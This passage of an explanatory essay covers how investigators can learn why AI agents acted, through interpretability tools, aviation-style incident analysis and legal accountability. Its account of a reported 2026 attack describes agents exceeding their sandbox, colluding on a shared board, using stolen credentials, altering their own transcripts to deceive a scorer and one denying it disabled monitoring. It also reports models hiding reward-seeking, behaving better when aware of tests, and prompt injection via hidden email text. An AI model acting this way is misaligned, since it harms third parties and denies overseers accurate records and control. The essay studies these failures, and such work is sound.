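| Its next move, from its inferred preferences | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Random guessing among four moves would be right 25 percent of the time, so the inferred preferences predicted the moves poorly, especially before reasoning. The other figures may have fallen even though the agent kept track of the grid. The probes used only the last three tokens of the prompt or the reasoning, and by the end of the reasoning, the activations at those tokens may contain more about the coming move and less about the map.

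Okcu and colleagues then measured how well each move fitted the agent's decoded belief and inferred preferences. They define the belief-action gap as:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s_a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the decoded belief about the current situation $s$, $a$ is the agent's move, $s_a$ is the situation the move leads to, and $g$ is the inferred value. The gap is the value the agent gave up by not making the best move according to its own belief and preferences. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise.

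However, the inferred preferences failed to predict more than half of the held-out moves, even after the model had reasoned. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences, not from a failure to act on beliefs. There is more direct evidence of such a failure in three cases where the agent moved into a wall, even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same map.

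The written reasoning also lagged behind the choice here. When the researchers made the agent choose at intermediate points, its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly committed to a move in the text. Its preference had settled before that commitment in all but about one of these decisions, typically 523 tokens earlier.

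### From represented information to a reason

Suppose a well-tested probe indicates that, just before the export, the retailer's agent represented the customer table as a test copy. The inference to history C has three steps:

1. The agent's activations represented the table as a test copy.
2. The model used that representation in choosing the export, and would otherwise have been less likely to choose it.
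3. The representation worked as a consideration in favor of exporting, and did not cause the export in some accidental way.

The probe supports only the first step. The main objection to going further is that a model can represent something without using it. Activations contain much that may have no bearing on the next action. For example, NLA descriptions have included a user's gender or occupation when the conversation made these easy to guess.

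Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then traced which internal features contributed to the answer and found features for both numbers, with the one for 491 having more influence. A probe could therefore have detected the tool's result in the model's internal states even though the model did not follow that result.

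The timing of a signal also matters. In the same case, NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. Similarly, if signs of a test copy appeared only after the agent had requested the export, they could not have led to the request.

### Changing the activations

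To test the second step, researchers can change the activations and check whether the action changes. In a common method called steering, they add a vector $v$ that stands for the information in question:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and a negative value subtracts the information. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to roughly 8 percent. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, unless the subtraction simply made it worse at everything.

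Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a model by editing NLA descriptions. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one activation and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations made odd answers more common, and it worked better than adding a random vector.

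This is good evidence that the model was using information about the reward. The edit probably changed the answer by changing what the model took the formula to mean, since it did not itself replace "even" with "odd". The result may not generalize far, because Opus 4.6's behavior on this prompt was brittle. In another experiment, an edit to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one about a mouse succeeded only about half the time.

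The grid-world agent was harder to steer. Okcu and colleagues could use activations at the end of its reasoning so far to predict fairly well how settled its choice was. But adding a vector for a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same as a random vector. At the most responsive layer, replacing all the activations at up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. A sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct had a much larger effect when added to the reasoning. It switched the agent's preference to that choice every time at points where the agent gave the move it eventually made a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time where that probability was at least 0.95.

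Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may have used the information even though their edits failed, since it may have relied on a copy at another layer or an earlier word. Their edits also tried to change which move the agent chose, whereas what they could decode was how settled the choice was.

For ticket 4471, the model's developer could subtract a "test copy" vector from the model's internal activations just before the export, then compare 50 runs with the subtraction to 50 without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent exports the table in 40 of 50 runs with no change, 39 of 50 when a random vector of the same size is subtracted, and 12 of 50 when the "test copy" vector is subtracted. The "test copy" representation would then very probably have contributed to the export. The subtraction doesn't change the agent's instructions or evidence, as adding a label such as "live data"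 to the prompt would, but it may also disturb other information that overlaps with the vector.

To test the third step, the developer would still have to check what the agent did in the other 38 runs. If it looked up only the one customer's order, it was still working sensibly on the ticket but avoided the full table, as expected if the mistake had been part of its reason. If it produced broken tool calls, the subtraction had probably just damaged its ability to use tools.

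### How far investigators can rely on these tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey argues that as models write down less of their reasoning, improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations becomes more urgent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general because many of the techniques are new and researchers don't understand their limits well.

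A positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If the retailer's developer found no trace of a scoring motive, the agent might have had none, or the developer might have applied the tool to the wrong layer or word.

Outside investigators may be unable to use these tools, which require the model as well as its transcripts. METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Even with access to the model,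 an investigator who ran an altered transcript through it would get activations that the agent never had.

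## What incident investigators need beyond the log

Air accident investigators often know exactly what a crew did and still have to work out why. Airliners carry two recorders that can survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and control positions, and US rules require at least 88 such measurements on newly built airliners. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew say, along with alarms, engine noise and the clicks of switches.

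For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder is a record of tool calls kept by the systems that receive them. The chain of thought is a looser match for the cockpit voice recorder, because an agent usually writes some reasoning before it acts, while pilots mostly speak to each other and may say nothing when alone.

### EgyptAir 990 and Germanwings 9525

On October 31, 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the dive in its 2002 report. The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was alone at the controls. The autopilot disconnected, the engines went to idle and the nose went down, while the relief first officer repeated "I rely on God" in Arabic. The captain came back and asked what was happening. The two halves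 of the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions, as they would if one man was pulling back on the controls and the other pushing forward.

The NTSB looked for a mechanical failure that could have produced the same data and found none. It attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and stated that the reason for his actions "was not determined". Egypt's aviation authority rejected this conclusion and argued for a mechanical fault. His words on the voice recording didn't settle the matter, because a religious man might say them before ending his life or in an emergency.

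In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 flew an Airbus with 150 people on board into a mountain in the French Alps. According to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, he waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The voice recorder picked up his breathing and the captain's attempts to get through the locked door.

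These recordings made an accident hard to believe, but a sudden illness or confusion might have explained part of what he did. Other evidence removed most of the remaining doubt. Data from the outbound flight that morning showed that he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit. Medical records showed that doctors had treated him for depression and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. German prosecutors found searches on his tablet about methods of suicide and the security of cockpit doors. The BEA concluded that he had planned the crash to kill himself.

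To learn why an agent attempted an action, investigators can check its other runs, which may show the same behavior, and its developer's records of how it was trained. They can also put the agent back in the same situation and change one thing to see whether it still attempts the action.

### Why the action made sense at the time

Most accidents involve people who were trying to do their jobs. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker therefore tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. An investigator who writes that a pilot should have noticed a warning has only compared the pilot's conduct with facts that became obvious later. It is more useful to reconstruct what the pilot could see, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention.

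Anyone investigating the retailer's export for ticket 4471 knows the table held real customers' data, but the agent may have seen only a table name that looked like a test copy. To apply Dekker's rule, the investigator would read the text the model had received by 02:14, in the order it arrived, and leave out everything discovered afterwards.

The rule has two weaknesses. It assumes good faith, which would have misled anyone who applied it to the Germanwings co-pilot. It also produces an account in which the action makes sense, but several such accounts can fit the same action, as Davidson pointed out. An investigator should therefore treat each account as a hypothesis and look for evidence that distinguishes it from the others. Sometimes the reconstruction shows that the action did not make sense even on the information available, and the investigator then has to explain the discrepancy.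 For example, Mythos 5 went on calling its surroundings simulated when most of what it had read suggested otherwise.

### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI agents. One of their models is a classification that aviation investigators use, which traces an accident from the organization through supervision and working conditions to the unsafe act. Their own framework has three kinds of factor:

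| Factor | What it covers | Information that bears mainly on it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the harness | Standing instructions, harness logs, design documents, records of changes |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent finds | User prompts, outside material, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

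Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps are relevant to all three kinds. The model's settings and access to the model itself are also relevant, mainly because they let an investigator reconstruct the incident.

They illustrate cognitive errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job, or misunderstand that a subscription has to charge customers repeatedly. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one was available, or build the right thing but forget to handle errors. Any of these mistakes could make the website faulty, but a clearer explanation of subscriptions would help only with the misunderstanding.

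The three kinds of factor usually form a chain. If hidden text in an email caused the export, a stranger had put an instruction in the email (contextual), the harness had let the email through unfiltered (system), and the agent had treated the instruction as one it should follow (cognitive). Identifying each factor separately is useful because different people can act on them.

System factors can be hard to find even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. An investigator with only the conversations would have seen the flattery but could not have learned about the changes.

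The framework's table of information seems too narrow because it treats user prompts and outside material as evidence of contextual factors only. Investigators also need them to identify most cognitive errors, because the evidence comes from comparing the agent's input with its output. For example, an investigator can't establish that an agent overlooked a warning without first establishing that the warning was in its input.

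Ezell and colleagues could use public information about EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, to identify the malicious email and the missing filter. They could not tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They would need the assistant's reasoning traces to investigate that, along with the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs.

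### When the transcript is too coarse

A record of an agent's steps may omit details needed to repair the damage. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through a case involving GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research summaries. A user reports that one summary contains false information. The model may have invented it, or someone may have tampered with a web page or planted a false document in the program's own collection.

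The log recorded the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model. From these, the analyst could rule out invention and tampered pages, which left the planted document as the remaining explanation. But the log did not record which function had loaded the document. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the analyst could use the log to narrow these only to 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand. The user still needed to know which file to delete from a collection that might hold hundreds, and the developers needed to know where to add logging.

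Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that links the activities described in a log to the code that performs them. In eight attacks on five programs, an analyst using Origin found the right call every time. Origin works for workflows but not for agents like the retailer's, which Cai and colleagues leave to future research.

The simplest remedy for such an agent is probably to record the source of each piece of text as it arrives. Otherwise, a transcript of ticket 4471 might contain the hidden instruction but present all the customer's emails as one block. The retailer would then know that the agent had read the instruction, but not which message or attachment to remove.

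### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The largest test of these ideas so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a flag as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

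*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed.

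The investigators started their first visit with about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI increased to about 285. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

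To check how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the source of each. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another six to an agent in the collection. The larger collection also let them correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some project. It was the name of an agent, and a later agent with almost the same name had coordinated hundreds of others.

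Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and checked selected passages themselves. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, which made it an awkward choice. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a deceptive code submission without making clear that the submission was deceptive. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar mistake with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

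### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The transcripts support this explanation over early accounts, which treated the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported on July 29 that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym and may not have considered this cheating.

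OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Only their mistaken belief in the scorer can explain what they did. No record of their actions could have revealed that belief, because the scorer did not exist.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

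| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two categories overlap, since an agent might seek another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

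In its technical report, OpenAI gives more weight to the possibility that the agents wanted solutions, stating that they inferred Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks. The best argument against that reading is that the agents already had the flags. This amounts to a version of the test that Ward and colleagues propose for intention, because the agents had secured one outcome and still went ahead with the attack. The flag alone was therefore not their goal. They may still have wanted a genuine solution, since that would have satisfied the scorer they imagined, although many had concluded that their task had no solution.

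An investigator could test this by rerunning the agents, telling them that the scorer checks only the flag, and seeing whether they still try to break into Hugging Face. If they don't, their belief about the scorer was probably necessary for the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this experiment, because the model behind about 95 percent of the agents was unavailable.

An agent's reasons also depended on messages from other agents. A quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. An investigator who read only one transcript would find the assignment but not the reason for it, which might be in the transcript of the agent that gave it.

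### What the agents knew about the rules

Agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. The researchers found strong evidence that many did, and found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

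A few agents held back. One recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

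This evidence comes from the agents' own reasoning, which can misrepresent why they acted. However, the statements are self-incriminating, and the agents who made them took great care over how their actions would look to a scorer. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and a search found no attempts to falsify it. This makes the admissions more credible than an excuse would be, but it doesn't show that the agents continued because of their stated excuse, that the task was impossible.

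### Transcripts that agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every alteration they found was a small test and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, and there was little sign that the agents intended to mislead human investigators. But the search missed some alterations the researchers knew about from elsewhere, and a more skillful alteration would be designed to be harder to find. They think it unlikely that they missed one of these, partly because they found no alterations that were more skillful than the obvious tests but short of a perfect forgery.

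In this case, the raw reasoning helped to expose a false record of actions. When an OpenAI agent denied disabling its monitoring, the record of actions showed that the denial was false. Investigators should therefore keep both and compare them, and should also have a record that the agent cannot access. The copy of the message board was weaker evidence because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages.

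The transcripts were missing an estimated 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the message board, because some recent activity was lost when the agents' working environments restarted. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Investigators need the order of events to support any claim about why an agent acted, because it cannot have acted on a message that it read afterwards.

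### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period to end on July 13, but agents went on to compromise more of the company's own systems by July 19. The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigation therefore covered contextual and cognitive factors far better than system factors. Investigators could show that many of ExploitGym's tasks, perhaps 30 to 40 percent, were impossible, and that these drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reports that OpenAI found 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22 percent. But impossible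 tasks don't fully explain the attack, because many agents can face one without attacking another company. OpenAI says it trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and that agents had an unintended message board during that training. The investigators were not allowed to pursue these facts, which may explain a great deal.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase many other passages. It also withheld some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. As Forlini points out, OpenAI's own report does not include the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the prompt's wording made cheating more likely.

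Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope, the evidence and whether investigators were invited back. The comparison with aviation supports them, since the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's consent and the airline does not choose the questions.

METR's defense is unusually frank. It took no payment apart from the computing credits. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies, and the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future, affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with sharing more data when asked and with setting a strong precedent. The main findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the arrangement did not soften them much. The defense is weaker for what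 the report omits, because readers cannot judge the importance of questions that nobody was allowed to ask.

Lack of access to the model is a harder problem for investigators than the redactions. After the incident, OpenAI shut the model down, encrypted it and blocked access to it, including for its own researchers. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous system. The weights still exist in restricted storage, so a later investigation could in principle run the model in a sealed environment with simulated tools. Until someone does, investigators have to explain the attack from what the agents wrote and did, without testing what would have changed their behavior.

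### What to preserve

These cases suggest five things that operators and developers should keep, each of which answers a different question:

| What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full context, with the source of each piece of text | What did the agent have in front of it? |
| The raw reasoning | What reasons did the agent write down before it acted? |
| Tool outputs, with times, recorded where the agent cannot change them | What did the agent actually do, and what came back? |
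| The model version, settings and record of changes | Which system acted, and had anything about it changed? |
| The ability to rerun the model | Would the agent have acted differently if one thing had been different? |

The full context includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, messages from other agents and any summary that replaced earlier text. If the retailer kept only the employee's request and the agent's reply, it could not apply Dekker's rule, because it would not know what the agent had read in between.

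A model's settings include the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, and the seed, a number that determines the random choices. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording both and giving investigators of serious incidents access to the model version and software that the agent was using. This makes it unnecessary to store the activations as well.

Operators also have to keep the records long enough for investigators to use them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that operators can extend when an investigation begins. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days without an extension, the last ones from the attack would have been gone on August 12, three days before the investigators received the nearly complete set.

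The retailer can itself store the context, the database's own record of the export, and the model version and settings. It depends on the model's developer for the raw reasoning and, unless the model is downloadable, for access to the same version for a rerun. If the developer returns encrypted reasoning, the retailer should keep that too, since the developer may be able to decrypt it later. The retailer should copy everything before changing the email filter, the table's label or the scoring, because a rerun would have to reproduce the situation as it was before those repairs.

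## What accountability requires of an explanation

After the retailer preserves its evidence, a customer, a regulator or a court may ask it to account for the export. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

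The retailer's agent fits the role of actor badly. It can write an explanation on request, but it has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. Its developer could retrain it or shut it down, which might prevent a repeat but would not help the customers whose data it exported. The forum will therefore deal with people and companies: the retailer, the employee on shift, the model's developer and, if they can be found, the sender of a malicious email.

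### Answerability, blame and liability

Answerability is the duty to give an account. To explain why its system permitted the export, the retailer needs the policy rationale, which is in the authorization log. A regulator would probably then ask why the retailer had a rule that opened every customer's record when one customer complained. The log doesn't include that reason, so the retailer would also need a record of who adopted the rule and why. If asked why the agent attempted the export, the retailer can hand over its evidence and, if the evidence is inconclusive, admit that it doesn't know.

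Blame is a judgment that someone was at fault, and which reasons matter depends on who is being blamed. The policy rationale is enough to blame the retailer for a loose rule. Blaming the employee requires knowing the employee's own motivating reason, because the employee might have requested the table for legitimate work or to steal it. Blaming an attacker requires evidence that the attacker's text led the agent to export the table.

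Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. Whether it depends on anyone's reasons varies with the legal standard.

### What a court needs to know about motive

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm however careful it was and whatever it intended. A new EU directive on defective products extends this approach to software, including AI systems, put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not what the software was trying to achieve. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. (The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it would probably not help customers whose data only leaked.)

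In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful party. A common summary comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < PL$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful export would cost $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and that half of this risk comes from hidden text in emails. Limiting the agent to the complaining customer's record would cost $2,000 and remove the whole risk, saving an expected 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 a year. Filtering emails would cost $4,000 and remove half the risk, saving an expected $5,000 a year. Considered separately, each precaution saves more than it costs, so a careful retailer would have taken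 it.

Neither calculation uses the agent's reason for the export on ticket 4471. But a claimant must also prove that the missing precaution made a difference. The narrower rule would have stopped the export in all four histories, while the filter would have stopped it only if hidden text was the cause. A customer therefore has to show what led to the export to win a suit over the missing filter, but not to win one over the rule.

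Developers may also argue that the harm was unforeseeable because it happened in a novel or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on U.S. negligence law, argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. That seems right, since otherwise developers would have a stronger defense the less anyone understood their agents.

Many crimes require the defendant to have had a particular mental state, and when an agent acts, there may be no person who had it. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, observes that the attack would have been a crime if a person had carried it out or if anyone at OpenAI had intended it, but that neither was true. Seldo asks whether it might still be criminal recklessness. That would usually depend on whether people at OpenAI knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The agents' reasoning might show that the agents knew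 they were out of bounds, but it could not show what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose to close this gap without investigating what goes on inside a model. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* starts from the view that present AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intention, a company might therefore avoid it by using AI.

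They recommend two methods that courts already use for people and corporations. When the law requires intent, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should have to take reasonable care. Stricter duties would still apply, so a company that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe those clients the same high standard of care as a human adviser would.

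The presumption could treat the exposure of customers' data in ticket 4471 as intended. Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the exposure was a side effect of earning a bonus. The two results don't conflict, because the presumption is a rule for assigning responsibility, not a finding about the model.

Ayres and Balkin justify treating people and programs differently by pointing to the purpose of subjective standards. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some understanding of the threatening nature of the words. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of being wrongly prosecuted. AI programs have no political liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

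The companies that make language models can be held accountable. To win a defamation case in the United States, a public figure has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a language model's designer would be liable for carelessness in its design or training. A cautious developer might respond by making its model refuse to discuss politicians, which would make it less useful to readers. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse malicious human speakers just because listeners wanted to hear them. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because the developer may have been careless without being malicious.

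In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, based on the evidence. They cite experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when such conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate this question of attribution from that of legal personhood, which they are content to reserve for human beings and entities the law designates.

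A factor test could distinguish an agent that mistook a live table for a test copy from one that exported the table for a higher score. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would treat both agents alike if exposure was foreseeable. The disadvantage of the factor test is that it requires extensive investigation. Two well-equipped teams studied Mythos 5 for weeks without establishing why its reasoning was biased, and an ordinary court would have far less to work with.

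O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry in *Law-Following AI* about agents that do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and want developers to design agents to obey the law. Designing agents this way complements company liability, since a payment after a disaster may come too late. But an agent can't follow a law against fraud without some working notion of what it would mean for it to intend to deceive, so the question of machine intention arises again at the design stage.

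Any approach based on risk also "comes with baggage", as Kaminski cautions in *The Developing Law of AI*. For example, a company might reduce its overall risk to a reasonable level and still owe no explanation or compensation to the people its agent harmed.

### Courts that judge the stated reason

Public agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and two U.S. Supreme Court cases show how courts review those reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought the company's preferred stock while its reorganization was pending. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert this stock into shares of the new company, based on what it took to be established principles about the duties of corporate managers.

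The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument based on its experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider it because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result on the new ground, and the Court upheld that result in 1947.

Under *Chenery*, an institution must defend its decision on the ground it gave, even if a better one exists. The retailer's regulator could apply the same standard. If the retailer had recorded that support agents needed full exports to detect duplicate accounts, the regulator could judge the rule on that ground and disregard a stronger justification that the retailer's lawyers offered later.

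The reason an agency records for a decision might also be false. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had approached other departments to find one that would request it.

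The Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported adding the citizenship question. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the stated reason was "contrived". The administration then dropped the question. The decision failed even though a good reason for it may have been available, much as Dadson was convicted despite a justification he did not know about.

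U.S. courts seldom go this far. They normally refuse to examine officials' mental processes without a strong showing of bad faith, and the majority accepted that an official may have unstated political reasons as well as the stated one. Emails and dates that nobody had written to justify the decision exposed the pretext. An investigator uses the same method when comparing an agent's chain of thought with its tool calls.

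The comparison with AI agents is limited, though, because an agency's statement of reasons is an official act and a chain of thought is not an official act of anyone. *Chenery* binds the agency to its stated reasons because Congress gave the decision to the agency, not to its lawyers or the courts. A court could reasonably hold the retailer to its stated reason for the rule, but has no similar ground for holding the retailer to what its agent wrote at 02:14.

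### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties to keep logs, report serious incidents and explain decisions. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. A support agent that looks up parcels would probably not count as high-risk.

| Duty | What the company must do | Kind of reason it reaches |
|---|---|---|
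| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build systems that automatically record events, and keep the logs for at least six months | None by itself, though a log may include the policy rationale |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report incidents linked to the system, investigate them and take corrective action | Explanatory reasons |
| Incidents with the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Document and report relevant information and possible corrective measures | Explanatory reasons, as far as the developer knows them |
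| Explanation (Article 86) | Tell an affected person the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The deployer's grounds for the decision |

The logging articles call for recording events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. They don't mention a model's reasoning, so a log like the retailer's could satisfy them. Article 73 is more demanding. A provider normally has 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

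The right to an explanation in Article 86 is narrower than its name suggests. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, that person could ask what part the system played and which factors mattered. The bank could answer without knowing whether the model had any goal. A customer whose record was in the retailer's export could not use Article 86, because the retailer had made no decision about that customer.

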